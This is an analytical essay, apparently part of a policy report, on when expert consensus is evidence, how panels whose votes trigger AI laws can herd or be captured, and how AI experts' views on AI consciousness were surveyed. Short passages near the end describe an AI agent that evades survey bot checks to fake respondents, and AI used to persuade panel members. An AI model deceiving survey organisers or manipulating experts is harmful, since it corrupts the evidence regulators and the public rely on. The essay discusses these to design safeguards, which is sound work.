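The EU's scientific panel needs 31 votes to send an alert, and the water law needs 20 to restrict developers. Both rules assume that each extra vote adds evidence. That is true only if the extra expert would be more likely to agree if the claim were true than if it were false. Miller's *When is consensus knowledge based?* discusses the philosopher Alvin Goldman's example of a group that blindly follows a guru. The group's agreement is no stronger evidence than the guru's word, however large the group is.

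### The jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out in 1785 how much a majority vote can add. Suppose that a claim is either true or false, that each of n judges has the same probability p of being right, and that one judge's mistake makes another's no more likely. For an odd number of judges, the chance that the majority is right is

P(correct majority) = Σ (n choose k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

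where the sum runs from k = (n + 1)/2 to n. If p is above one half, this chance rises with n and approaches certainty. With 51 judges who are each right 60 per cent of the time, at least 26 will be right about 93 per cent of the time. Three such judges manage only 65 per cent, and 201 reach 99.8. If each judge is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority of 51 will be right about 7 per cent of the time.

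According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, philosophers dispute both of Condorcet's conclusions, that larger groups are more reliable and that huge ones are almost infallible. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, argue that the premises of independence and competence are in tension. In a technical field, people become competent largely by learning the same facts from the same sources, so they also pick up the same mistakes.

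Dietrich and List point out in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that the members of many expert panels base their votes on the same evidence. The water law deliberately creates this situation by giving every member the same file of test results. Suppose the file points to the right answer 80 per cent of the time, and each member interprets it correctly 75 per cent of the time. One member alone would be right 65 per cent of the time. A huge panel would almost always interpret the file correctly, but it would still be wrong in the 20 per cent of cases where the file was misleading.

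### What a correlated panel is worth

Statisticians measure how far errors go together with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 when one expert's error tells you nothing about another's and 1 when they match perfectly. If each expert's error has variance σ², and every pair of experts has the same correlation, the variance of their average is σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. An average of m independent experts has a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent judgements:

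m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

| Correlation between errors | 10 experts | 50 experts | 200 experts | Most any panel can reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 50 | 200 | No limit |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 14.5 | 18.3 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 8.5 | 9.6 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

With a correlation of 0.3, quadrupling the panel from 50 to 200 adds about a tenth of an expert.

The formula assumes that the experts are equally accurate, that every pair's errors are equally correlated, and that the organisers take a simple average. It also covers only errors that vary between experts or questions. If everyone in a field consistently underestimates a risk by 20 points, a larger panel does not reduce that error, whatever ρ is.

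In practice, correlations tend to be higher within a group than between groups. If 50 experts come from two equal groups, with a correlation of 0.3 inside each group and none between them, they are worth 6.1 independent judges, compared with 3.2 if the correlation were 0.3 across the whole panel. Recruiting from a second school of thought therefore helps far more than recruiting 150 more people from the first.

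The formula applies to numerical estimates and is only a rough guide to yes-or-no votes. But a standard model of correlated votes, the beta-binomial, gives similar results. If each member is right 60 per cent of the time and their votes have a correlation of 0.3, the majority of even a very large panel will be right only about 64 per cent of the time.

Correlation also changes how strongly a given level of agreement supports a claim. Suppose a claim starts at even odds, and 20 of 30 independent members, each right 60 per cent of the time, accept it. The ten-vote margin multiplies the odds by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, which makes the claim 98 per cent likely. If the members' errors are so correlated that all 30 provide only as much information as three independent members, the result is more like a vote of two to one, and the claim is only 60 per cent likely.

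Nobody knows ρ, the correlation between members' errors, for a panel on AI risk. Organisers could use seed questions, whose answers they already know, to check whether members make the same errors, but members' errors might be more or less similar on the question the panel was convened to answer.

### How herding starts

Experts can come to agree through a series of individually sensible decisions, which economists call an information cascade. Abhijit Banerjee and, independently, Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described it in 1992. Suppose panel members announce their votes in turn, and each has a private piece of evidence that is right 60 per cent of the time. The first two members follow their own evidence. If both vote yes, the third should vote yes too, even with evidence pointing the other way, because two pieces of evidence outweigh one. Every later member is in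 the same position, so the votes from the third onward add no new information.

The first two members are both right 36 per cent of the time and both wrong 16 per cent of the time. If they disagree, the process starts again with the next pair. The cascade therefore settles on the wrong answer with probability 0.16/(0.16 + 0.36), or about 31 per cent, while a majority of 51 equally accurate, independent voters would be wrong only 7 per cent of the time. An observer would see near-unanimity whether the cascade was right or wrong.

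A secret ballot prevents herding within a panel, but something similar can happen across a field over years of conferences and interviews, where prominent people speak first and most often. Miller describes how, from the mid-1950s, doctors agreed for about thirty years that excess acid caused stomach ulcers, partly because a prominent scientist had published an influential paper that seemed to rule out bacteria as the cause. In 1984 Barry Marshall infected himself with the bacteria to challenge the consensus, and in 2005 he and Robin Warren won the Nobel Prize for showing that it was wrong.

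People who learned from the same teachers and read the same papers tend to overlook the same things, so shared training produces agreement even when nobody copies anyone else. People also conform to avoid standing out. In a 1955 experiment, the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard found that people still conformed when they answered anonymously, though less than they otherwise did. Delphi's anonymity should therefore reduce the pressure to conform but not eliminate it.

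### Does seeing other people's answers help?

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked them factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland had recorded in 2006. Each student answered every question five times and earned money for accurate answers. Between rounds, students saw the group's average for some questions, everyone's answers for others, and neither for the rest.

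Seeing other people's answers made participants' estimates much more alike without significantly reducing the group's error. It also tended to leave the true value near the edge of the range of answers, so an official who assumed it lay near the middle would be misled more often. Participants nevertheless became more confident. If the same thing happens on an expert panel, asking members how sure they are will not reveal the problem.

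In 2017 Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola published a larger experiment with a more encouraging result. They recruited 1,360 people online and put most of them in networks of 40 to estimate quantities such as the number of sweets in a jar. In decentralised networks, where everyone had the same number of contacts, participants saw their contacts' average answer and revised their own twice. The spread of answers fell by 43 per cent, as expected from Lorenz's work, but the error of the group's average also fell, by 10 per cent. People whose first answers were accurate changed them less, so the others gradually moved closer to the correct answer.

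In centralised networks, one randomly chosen person had far more contacts than anyone else, and the group followed that person. The error of the group's average answer fell by 43 per cent when that person's first answer pulled the group towards the truth, and rose by 19 per cent when it pulled the group away.

The two experiments conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Simulations by Becker's team indicate that Lorenz's experiment was too small to detect an improvement of this size reliably. The researchers also emphasised different things, since a group's average can get worse while its members get better. Pilgrim and Becker (2024), in *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy*, express the relationship as

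change in average individual error = change in group error + change in variance

where each error is a squared distance from the truth. Suppose the true value is 100 and three people guess 60, 80 and 130, for an average of 90. They talk, and their guesses become 80, 85 and 90. All three are now closer to the truth, but the average has slipped to 85. In the six experiments that Pilgrim and Becker reanalysed, the spread of answers fell in 90 per cent of 2,236 trials, and individuals were usually more likely to improve than to get worse, even where the group's average deteriorated.

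That helps anyone who wants better-informed experts, but a trigger depends on the panel's combined answer. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants and found that social influence's effect on the combined answer depends partly on how the first estimates are distributed. When a few people guess wildly high, as some of Lorenz's students did, the average is poor to begin with, and giving one person extra influence tends to help. When the estimates are spread more evenly, equal influence works better. Almaatouq and colleagues regard Delphi as relatively decentralised and open discussion as more centralised, because talkative or persuasive people dominate it.

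The evidence supports letting experts exchange information, provided nobody has much more influence than the rest. Their answers are closer together afterwards, but the evidence doesn't support treating that as extra proof that they are right. A law that measured agreement by the spread of final answers would reward a panel for herding.

### Miller's conditions and the AI field

Complete independence is neither possible nor desirable, since experts learn from each other's criticism and rely on each other's results. Miller therefore asks what best explains a consensus. If the best explanation is that the experts know something, outsiders can reasonably rely on their agreement. Miller proposes three conditions, which a field can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

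- **Social calibration**: the experts share basic assumptions and standards of evidence, and agree on what they are agreeing about. This is unrelated to the calibration of probabilities.
- **Apparent consilience of evidence**: several kinds of evidence seem to support the view, and the experts are not ignoring or suppressing evidence against it.
- **Social diversity**: people with different backgrounds, interests and sources of money share the view.

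To show why varied evidence is not enough, Miller imagines a consensus that passive smoking does not cause lung cancer. Population studies and chemical analyses both support it, but tobacco companies turn out to have helped fund all of them. The companies' interest may therefore have shaped all of the evidence, even though it looked varied.

Research on advanced AI meets these conditions unevenly. Researchers agree most on what a claim means when it reports a specific test result, and least when it uses words such as "superintelligence", which even one bill's summary and full text seem to define differently. Varied evidence is hard to obtain because a few companies build the most capable systems and control much of the access to them. Ten studies of the same three companies' models are therefore less independent than ten studies of ten unrelated chemicals.

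AI companies pay for much of the research on AI, and philanthropies worried about catastrophe pay for much of the work on safety. These funders often want different things, so a conclusion deserves more trust if researchers funded by each of them accept it, along with academics who depend on neither, than if it is popular with only one group.

But Miller's ulcer case shows that groups with different interests can favour the same mistake. Drug companies had little reason to support the bacterial theory, because a single course of antibiotics would replace years of antacids. Physiologists had separate reasons to think that bacteria could not survive in the stomach. In AI, a company seeking investors and a campaign group seeking donors may both benefit if people think a system is extremely powerful, so their agreement on that point is weaker evidence than their usual hostility would suggest.

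### Remedies and their limits

The simplest safeguard is to collect private answers before discussion and publish them alongside the final ones. If agreement rises from 55 to 85 per cent, readers can ask what changed the panellists' minds. Collecting private answers can't undo herding that happened in the field before the panel met.

If panel members publish their reasons and 20 of them cite the same test report, readers can see that those votes depend on one piece of evidence. But people don't always know or admit why they believe something, and may cite a respectable paper when they are really following a colleague. Publishing each member's full probability distribution shows whether members are more uncertain than the average suggests, but not whether they have all overlooked the same thing.

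A cleverer approach is the "surprisingly popular" method, which Drazen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed in 2017. It asks members to predict each other's answers as well as give their own, and chooses the answer that gets more votes than the panel predicted. Suppose 12 of the water panel's 30 members know of an obscure break-in at a foreign utility. They say the claim is true and expect 35 per cent of the panel to say so. The other 18 say it is false and expect 20 per cent to call it true. The average prediction is that 26 per cent will say "true", but 40 per cent do, so the method chooses "true" even though most members said "false". The reasoning is that people with unusual knowledge expect to be outnumbered, while the rest don't realise how many colleagues have a reason to disagree.

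Prelec's earlier Bayesian truth serum, from 2004, uses the same information to reward honesty. Part of each member's score is

ln(actual share giving the member's answer / geometric mean of the predicted shares)

In the example, those who say "true" get ln(0.40/0.250), or 0.47, and those who say "false" get ln(0.60/0.736), or −0.20. The rest of the score rewards accurate predictions. In theory, members of a large group do best by answering honestly if everyone else does too and if people who share an opinion draw the same conclusions from it about what others think.

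Neither method can detect a mistake that the whole panel shares. The surprisingly popular answer can also be a fringe belief. If everyone expects 5 per cent of the panel to hold it and 10 per cent do, the method will select it. A government would struggle to describe either result as a consensus. It would do better to treat a surprisingly popular answer as a reason to ask the minority what they know, and then have the panel vote again.

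### AI systems as panel members

Some researchers have tried filling a Delphi panel with AI models, which are cheap and quick and can be questioned repeatedly. In *PSI-Delphi*, Khan and Prithula asked Gemini 3 Pro, ChatGPT 5.2 and DeepSeek v3 to score how much protection students, data, the integrity of knowledge and three other things deserve when schools use generative AI. The models then saw each other's scores and reasons. After two rounds, they agreed exactly on four of the six and differed by half a point on the others.

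The question has no known answer, so the study shows that models can converge but not that they converge on anything true. The way they converged is also not reassuring, because one model changed nothing while another changed five of its six scores and ended up matching the first on five. The paper also seems to have recorded the second model's original scores against the wrong items. For example, it lists institutions at 5, but according to the model's explanation, that score was lowered from 7. If the explanations are right, the models disagreed more at the start than the paper reports, and feedback accounts for more of the later agreement. Khan and Prithula present the method as a complement to human experts for early exploration, with people checking the results.

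Models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues tested more than 350 language models and found that, on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Some of that overlap probably comes from questions with one tempting wrong answer, which would mislead people too. But the more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. Those models are now old, and the result comes from questions with known answers, so it is only indirect evidence about how today's models would judge a disputed risk. If three models' errors had a correlation of 0.6, together they would provide about as much information as 1.4 independent judges. Asking one model the same question a thousand times would average out its random variation but not its systematic errors.

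AI can be more useful as an assistant to human members, for instance by searching for evidence against the majority's view, but it can also make their errors more alike. If all 30 members rely on one model's summary of the test results, an omission in that summary affects every vote. Organisers could randomly assign members to different models or to no model, and compare the groups' answers before anyone sees the panel's total.

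## Manufactured consensus, captured panels and strategic answers

Experts usually herd unintentionally, but once a panel's answer can change the law, people who care about the result have a reason to distort it. They can change who sits on the panel, what evidence its members see, or what the members say they believe.

Blocking a trigger this way is often easier than setting it off, since any 11 members of the water law's panel can stop the restrictions. If 22 of the 30 members honestly accept the claim, replacing three of them with opponents prevents the trigger from being met.

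### The vaccine committee

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices advises the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on vaccines. Several federal laws give its advice practical force. For example, once the CDC's director adopts the committee's recommendation of a vaccine, private insurers must cover that vaccine at no charge to the patient.

On 9 June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members of the CDC's vaccine advisory committee. Kennedy wrote that this would restore public trust, and that the administration could not otherwise have appointed a majority until 2028. According to BioWorld's *US HHS guts vaccine advisory committee*, 13 of the 17 had joined the year before, and the health department accused the Biden administration of trying to "lock in public health ideology". Kennedy's complaint about who controlled the votes had some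 merit, since an outgoing government can pack a panel just as an incoming one can, but it gave no reason to think the members were wrong about vaccines. He also cited secrecy and conflicts of interest, although Manatt's *Secretary Kennedy Fires, Quickly Renames CDC Vaccine Advisory Committee Members* notes that the committee already met in public and published its members' conflicts.

Kennedy named the first replacements two days later. That month the new committee voted against flu vaccines containing the preservative thimerosal. In September it voted to stop recommending COVID-19 vaccines routinely. In December it voted 8 to 3 to leave hepatitis B vaccination to parents when the mother tests negative for the virus. The CDC adopted all three changes. In January 2026 the agency cut the number of vaccines it routinely recommends for children from 17 to 11, without consulting even the new committee.

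The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued. In *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), Judge Murphy relied on the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires such panels to be "fairly balanced" in their members' views and in the work they have to do. Only six of the 15 members appeared to have meaningful experience with vaccines. The usual selection process took about two years, while Kennedy's took less than four months. Murphy suspended the appointments of 13 members, the three votes and the January changes until the case is decided. This brought back the vaccine schedule of June 2024, according to Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Court Order Presses Pause on New ACIP Committee* (2026).

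The ruling came nine months after the dismissals, and the government could still rewrite one of the standards it relied on. Murphy had cited the committee's charter, which required expertise in vaccines or immunisation. CIDRAP's *New ACIP charter could allow RFK Jr. to further restrict vaccine access* reports that a new charter requires only that members collectively have "a balanced range of scientific, clinical, and public health expertise". Kennedy still makes the final decision on who joins, according to CIDRAP's *State of U.S. Vaccine Policy* (2026).

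The government appealed only against the block on appointments. At a hearing in October, the chief judge said Murphy had not explained the legal basis for the block (Raymond, 2026, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments*). Explaining it is difficult because Murphy's own count implies that four of the 13 suspended members did have relevant experience. No decision on the appeal was publicly known by early December 2026.

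Meanwhile the committee had stopped meeting. ARY News' *COVID shots, newer vaccines in limbo* warned that new vaccines could go on sale without any federal recommendation. So a court that suspends a captured panel can also cause triggers to be missed. A law could reduce that risk by letting the previous members serve until lawful replacements arrive.

### Manufactured dissent

In 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, chose five well-known critics of mainstream climate science for a Climate Working Group: John Christy, Judith Curry, Steven Koonin, Ross McKitrick and Roy Spencer. Their report, released that July, argued that warming from carbon dioxide would do less economic damage than people commonly believe, and that drastic cuts in emissions could do more harm than good. The same day, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) cited the report in proposing to revoke its 2009 finding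 that greenhouse gases endanger the public. That finding was the legal basis for limiting greenhouse gas emissions from vehicles.

More than 85 scientists, organised by Andrew Dessler and Robert Kopp, responded with a review of over 400 pages, in which they accused the five of using evidence selectively and misrepresenting studies. The US National Academies concluded that the 2009 finding was accurate and that the evidence for it had grown stronger. Two campaign groups sued, and Wright disbanded the working group in September. In January 2026 a federal judge ruled that the department had broken the same law on advisory committees. The EPA still revoked the finding the next month, but based its final decision on legal arguments instead of the group's report.

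All five members had published research, and some of their criticisms may be right. But we can learn very little about the field from their agreement, because Wright chose them. Suppose that 3 per cent of a field of 10,000 researchers doubt that a danger is serious. Five people drawn at random would all be doubters about once in 41 million draws. But someone choosing the members could fill ten unanimous panels of 30 from the field's 300 doubters. Companies that pick their own food-safety panels can produce agreement in the same way.

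### Paid research and petitions

Changing the evidence can distort a consensus even if nobody interferes with the panel. Miller imagines a consensus on passive smoking in which tobacco companies had funded all the evidence, and the industry attempted something similar. From 1954, US cigarette companies spent hundreds of millions of dollars on research through a body later called the Council for Tobacco Research. Many of the studies were sound but concerned other possible causes of cancer, such as genetics, which helped the companies argue that the case against smoking was still unsettled.

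In 1998, Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined 106 reviews of research on passive smoking. Among reviews by authors with ties to the tobacco industry, 94 per cent concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 13 per cent of the others. The companies could have produced this result without changing anyone's mind, by paying researchers who already doubted the danger to write more.

Petitions are an easier way to create an impression of doubt. The Oregon Petition, launched in 1998, denied there was convincing evidence that greenhouse gases would cause catastrophic warming. It eventually collected more than 31,000 signatures, but anyone with a bachelor's degree in any of a broad range of sciences could sign, and the organisers' own list includes only 39 climatologists. The mailing also contained an article laid out like a paper in the National Academy of Sciences' journal, and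 the academy publicly dissociated itself from the petition. When Scientific American traced 26 signatories who claimed doctorates in climate-related fields, 11 still agreed with the petition, six would no longer sign and three could not remember it.

### Misleading a panel with real results

James Weatherall, Cailin O'Connor and Justin Bruner modelled a subtler method in *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2020). Scientists in the model compare a familiar action, which works half the time, with a new one that works slightly more often. They test the new action when they think it is better, share their results and update their beliefs. Policymakers run no tests but hear from some of the scientists and from a propagandist, who passes on only the real results in which the new action did badly. In many simulations, all the scientists correctly concluded that the new action was better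 while the policymakers became confident that it was worse.

A developer could use the same trick on the file of test results that the water panel reads. Suppose an AI system breaks into a test utility in 55 per cent of attempts, and the panel has to judge whether the true rate is 55 or 45 per cent. The developer makes 1,000 attempts and records them in batches of ten. By chance, about 26 of the 100 batches will contain fewer than five successes. If the developer submits only those batches, a panel member who initially considers the two rates equally likely and treats the batches as a fair sample will typically conclude that the probability of the correct rate is less than one in a million.

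Small studies make selective reporting easier. The system would fail more often than not in about one in ten batches of 100, but in less than one in a thousand batches of 1,000. The panel therefore needs the full record of tests, including those the developer would prefer to leave out.

### Who pays for AI research

Something similar has happened on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks AI models by users' votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reported that some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best score. Meta tried 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. The site's organisers disputed the analysis, and some of the researchers worked for Cohere, a competing AI company.

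Funding also affects which questions researchers ask. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Ilan Strauss and colleagues compared safety research from five leading AI companies and six universities. The companies increasingly concentrated on aligning and testing models before release, and paid less attention to problems that appear once people use them. In December 2025, *Wired* reported that an OpenAI economist had resigned over concerns that the company was reluctant to publish findings about AI's economic harms. OpenAI disputed this.

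Stronger evidence comes from research on social media, a neighbouring field where companies also control much of the data. Joseph Bak-Coleman and colleagues, including O'Connor, found in January 2026 that about half of the studies in leading journals had disclosable ties to industry. Most of these studies did not disclose them.

These studies suggest that company money and access influence what researchers examine and what reaches the public. They don't show that funded AI researchers draw different conclusions from the same evidence, though Barnes and Bero found something closer to that in research on smoking. A panel on AI should still ask who paid for each study it reviews and which tests nobody has funded.

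### Why a live trigger invites exaggeration

When a panel's answer changes the law, an expert might get the policy they want by exaggerating, whereas in an ordinary survey they would only change a statistic. How well exaggerating works depends on how the organisers combine the answers. The table shows a panel of nine whose honest probabilities are 5, 10, 20, 30, 40, 40, 50, 60 and 70 per cent.

| What the members write | Mean | Median |
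|---|---|---|
| Everyone answers honestly | 36% | 40% |
| The member at 70 writes 95 | 39% | 40% |
| The member at 5 writes 95 | 46% | 40% |
| The members at 5, 10 and 20 all write 95 | 64% | 60% |

Moving one answer from 5 to 95 per cent raises the mean by ten points. Here the median stays at 40, but only because two members gave that answer. If one of them had answered 45, the median would have risen to 45.

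The economist Hervé Moulin proved in 1980 that medians have a special resistance to lying. The theorem assumes that each person has an ideal result and likes other results less the further they are from it in either direction. It covers rules that use only people's stated ideals, treat everyone alike and never choose a result that everyone would like to move in the same direction. If nobody can ever gain by lying, the rule must have the form

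result = median(x₁, …, xₙ, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)

where the x's are the n people's answers and the a's are n − 1 values fixed in advance. Someone whose ideal is above the result gains nothing by answering higher still, and answering below the result can only pull it further away.

With nine people, setting four of the fixed values to 0 and four to 100 gives the ordinary median. Setting five to 0 and three to 100 gives the fourth-lowest answer, which is at least 80 exactly when six or more people answer at least 80. A two-thirds headcount like the water law's therefore belongs to the same family.

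Unfortunately, the theorem applies to the result people want, which may differ from the probability they believe. Suppose a law restricts an AI system when the panel's median reaches 17 per cent, because legislators think failing to act is five times as bad as acting needlessly. One member believes the danger is 10 per cent likely but thinks failing to act is twenty times as bad. That member wants the restriction and can make it more likely by answering 20 per cent. If the law states the ratio of harms openly, experts know what their answers will do, but those who dislike the ratio can still adjust their answers.

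A bloc can also move a median, as the table's last row shows. On a panel of nine, any five members who give the same number set the median. Paying experts later for accuracy would make lying more costly, but only where somebody eventually learns the answer. If the restrictions work, the predicted harm may never happen, and nobody will know which experts were right.

### What AI adds

AI makes it cheap to fake survey respondents. In November 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood described an AI agent that passed 99.8 per cent of standard survey checks for careless or automated answers, at a cost of about five cents per completed survey. He calculated that in seven national polls before the 2024 US election, 10 to 52 false responses would have been enough to change the predicted winner.

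A panel of named people whose identities the organisers have checked is much harder to infiltrate than one recruited through an open web form, as the 272-expert risk study's was in part. A real expert could still let an AI system answer the questionnaire, but a short interview about the reasons for their answers would make that harder to hide.

AI can also be used to put pressure on real members. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. These results don't show that AI can change specialists' minds about questions in their own field. But a company that needs only three votes could aim a tailored campaign at 30 known people for very little money, so members should at least report attempts to lobby them.

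### Which safeguards would have helped?

Fixed terms did not protect the 17 vaccine advisers, because Kennedy could dismiss them before their terms ended. A law could allow dismissal only for misconduct. But after the Supreme Court's ruling on the preventive-care task force, this protection might be unconstitutional for a US panel whose votes change the law.

Staggering the terms would answer Kennedy's complaint about entrenchment and slow a takeover. If ten of the water panel's 30 seats fell vacant each year, a new government would be one vote short of a veto after its first round of appointments but would gain a veto after its second.

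Dividing the appointments helps for the same reason. If a minister, a parliamentary committee and a science academy each chose ten members, none of them could block the trigger alone. But the minister's party may also control the committee, and together their 20 appointees would be enough to activate or block the trigger.

Disclosing interests helps outsiders judge a panel, but it can also make the advice more biased. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005) had people advise others on the value of coins in a jar, and paid some advisers more when the others guessed too high. Advisers who had to disclose this exaggerated more than those who didn't, and the guessers didn't discount the advice enough. This is another reason to let company staff give evidence but not vote.

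Registering the question, the threshold, the closing date and the planned tests in advance would make selective reporting much easier to spot. Evidence from medicine is encouraging. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) found that 17 of 30 large US heart trials published before 2000, when registration became standard, reported a significant benefit, compared with two of 25 published afterwards. Other changes in medicine may explain part of the drop. Registration would not prevent bias in the question itself, because organisers could register a biased question and then ask it exactly as registered.

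An outside auditor could catch a missing batch of tests or a miscounted vote by comparing the published result with the original answers, the invitation list and the developer's test logs. The auditor also needs the power to report on the panel's balance before the vote, because this comparison would not catch a minister who lawfully filled the panel with people from one school of thought.

Publishing each member's answer under their name is the most difficult choice. It lets journalists compare the answer with the member's earlier work and sources of income, which should discourage some exaggeration. It may also change the discussion. Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat (2018) studied the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee before and after its members learned that meeting transcripts would become public. After learning this, less experienced members prepared more thoroughly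 but also conformed more.

Naming voters also helps anyone who wants to reward or punish a vote. A secret ballot makes bribery risky, because the buyer cannot check how the member voted. Governments can apply pressure too. Murphy recounts that on the day the American Academy of Pediatrics published its own vaccine recommendations, Kennedy publicly warned that advice departing from the CDC's list was not shielded from liability. A panel member who expected similar treatment might well hesitate to disagree with a minister.

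A reasonable compromise is to publish the members' names and interests from the start, and to publish their answers and reasons under code numbers as soon as the vote closes. The auditor would keep the list matching codes to names and release it after perhaps five years. Colleagues might still recognise some members by their arguments, and a member who took a bribe could go undetected until the list was released. But an employer or minister would find it harder to punish a particular vote while the decision still mattered.

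## Measuring agreement on AI moral status

Even an honest and independent panel needs a claim that evidence can help to settle, and moral status is a hard case. An entity has moral status if it is owed moral consideration for its own sake and not just its owner's, as a dog is and a car is not. A tightening trigger might limit what developers could do to an AI system once enough experts agreed that the system had moral status.

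### Four questions in one

Most of the debate is about consciousness, or subjective experience. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola et al., 2025) defines this as the ability to experience the world from a single point of view, including perceptions and feelings such as pain. Sentience usually means the narrower ability to have experiences that feel good or bad. A panel voting on an AI system's moral status would be answering at least four questions at once.

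| Question | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|
| Could any AI system be conscious? | Mostly theory, such as whether consciousness comes from what a system does or from what it is made of |
| Is this particular system conscious? | Partly evidence, but theories disagree about which evidence matters |
| Is consciousness necessary for moral status, and is it enough? | Ethics |
| What protection should follow? | Ethics and politics |

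People can give the same answer to the combined question for unrelated reasons. Seth's *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* (2026) argues that consciousness is more likely to be a property of life than of computation. Hoel and Aguirre's *The Rights Monster* (2026) leaves open the possibility of artificial consciousness, but argues that even a conscious frontier system would have the wrong kind of consciousness to be a person. Brookings' *Do AI systems have moral status?* (2025) lists six possible conditions for moral status, including agency and the ability to live among other conscious beings. Someone who required all six might answer no for a system that could suffer.

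The neuroscientist Steve Fleming suspects in *Unconscious by default?* (2026) that confident claims on both sides are shorthand for moral stances. Asking the four questions separately would at least show where the members disagree. Only the second question is a good subject for an expert vote, but it is also the only one whose answer nobody can check.

### Why the experts can't be tested

Cooke's method needs seed questions, whose answers the organisers can find out. Organisers could write good ones about what AI systems do. For example, they could ask experts to predict the result of an experiment like Jack Lindsey's at Anthropic, in which he inserted a concept into a model's internal processing to see whether the model would report it. The organisers could then check the predictions against the result.

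Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026) point out in *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* that researchers can never directly assess which systems are conscious. Almost everyone agrees that adult humans are conscious and thermostats are not, but these cases can't show which experts are best at judging whether a chatbot is conscious, because every expert gets them right.

Asking a chatbot whether it has experiences doesn't help much either. *The state of AI consciousness research*, an overview from August 2026, describes an experiment in which Cameron Berg and colleagues adjusted features linked to deception inside an open model. The model claimed to have experiences in 96 per cent of responses when they suppressed those features, and in 16 per cent when they amplified them. This counts against the idea that the model was just telling users what they wanted to hear. But it learned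 from text in which people often describe their experiences, so it may have been repeating that language.

An agreed theory could replace a direct check, but *AI and Consciousness* (2026) notes that many of the theories behind expert opinion are incompatible. Experts can also disagree about what one theory implies. Global workspace theory holds that information becomes conscious when a system makes it available to many of its specialised parts at once. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026) recounts that some philosophers argue current AI agents may already meet the theory's conditions, while a large team of scientists and philosophers assessed AI systems against several theories, including this one, and found no strong candidate for consciousness.

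### What the surveys found

The PhilPapers survey asked professional philosophers about AI consciousness in 2020, two years before ChatGPT was released. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that 3 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that current AI systems were conscious, while 82 per cent rejected or leaned against it. About 39 per cent accepted or leaned towards consciousness in future systems. A panel could therefore show broad consensus that today's systems are not conscious while its members disagreed about whether AI could ever be.

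In May 2024, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed 582 AI researchers (6.2 per cent of those invited) and 825 US adults. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) reports an early 2025 survey of 67 specialists in digital minds, AI, philosophy, forecasting and related fields. It defines a digital mind as any computer system capable of subjective experience, so the term could cover simulated brains as well as chatbots.

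| Who answered | Already exists | By about 2030 | Mid-century | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (Dreksler and colleagues) | 1% | 25% by 2034 | – | 70% |
| US public (Dreksler and colleagues) | 5% | 30% by 2034 | – | 60% |
| Invited specialists (Caviola and Saad) | 4.5% by the end of 2025 | 20% by 2030 | 50% by 2050 | 65% |

These are median probabilities that some AI or computer system has subjective experience, not that any particular one does. A trigger for protecting a particular system would need a separate question about that system.

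As in the 2023 survey of AI authors, the question's format affected the answers. When Dreksler and colleagues asked the public how likely it was that AI systems with subjective experience would exist by 2100, the answer was 60 per cent, but when they asked by what year the chance would reach 90 per cent, the answer was 2075. The second question had no option for "never", although the typical member of the public gave "never" a 25 per cent chance when asked separately.

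Caviola and Saad asked specialists to count only minds with at least roughly a human's capacity for welfare, a stricter test than Dreksler's. Even so, the specialists gave a higher probability than the AI researchers that a qualifying system would exist by 2025. The likely reason is selection, since Caviola and Saad recruited partly through networks of people who study digital minds. They warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who take the idea seriously.

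Their results also varied by profession. The median probability of a digital mind by 2040 was 50.5 per cent among digital minds researchers, 50 among AI specialists, 35 among philosophers and other academics, and 15 among professional forecasters. The last figure is unreliable because there were only seven forecasters. Still, someone drafting a policy trigger could easily determine the result by choosing which of these groups to count. The AI specialists guessed that their group's median would be 32 per cent. They may have overestimated how unusual their opinions were, or failed to allow for who had agreed to take part.

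The instructions narrowed the range of answers further. *Forecasting digital minds takeoff scenarios Jan 2025* (2025), the document shown to participants, told them not to use any notion of experience under which it is controversial whether anything has experience. This kept the answers comparable but left little room for philosophers who think consciousness, as people usually conceive of it, is an illusion.

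Caviola doesn't claim special authority for the results. In PRISM's *A Future with Digital Minds?*, he says his own estimate is perhaps slightly lower than the survey's, but he usually defers to the survey when people ask for it. He hopes to repeat the survey to track trends. If many experts also deferred to it, the next survey might partly measure herding.

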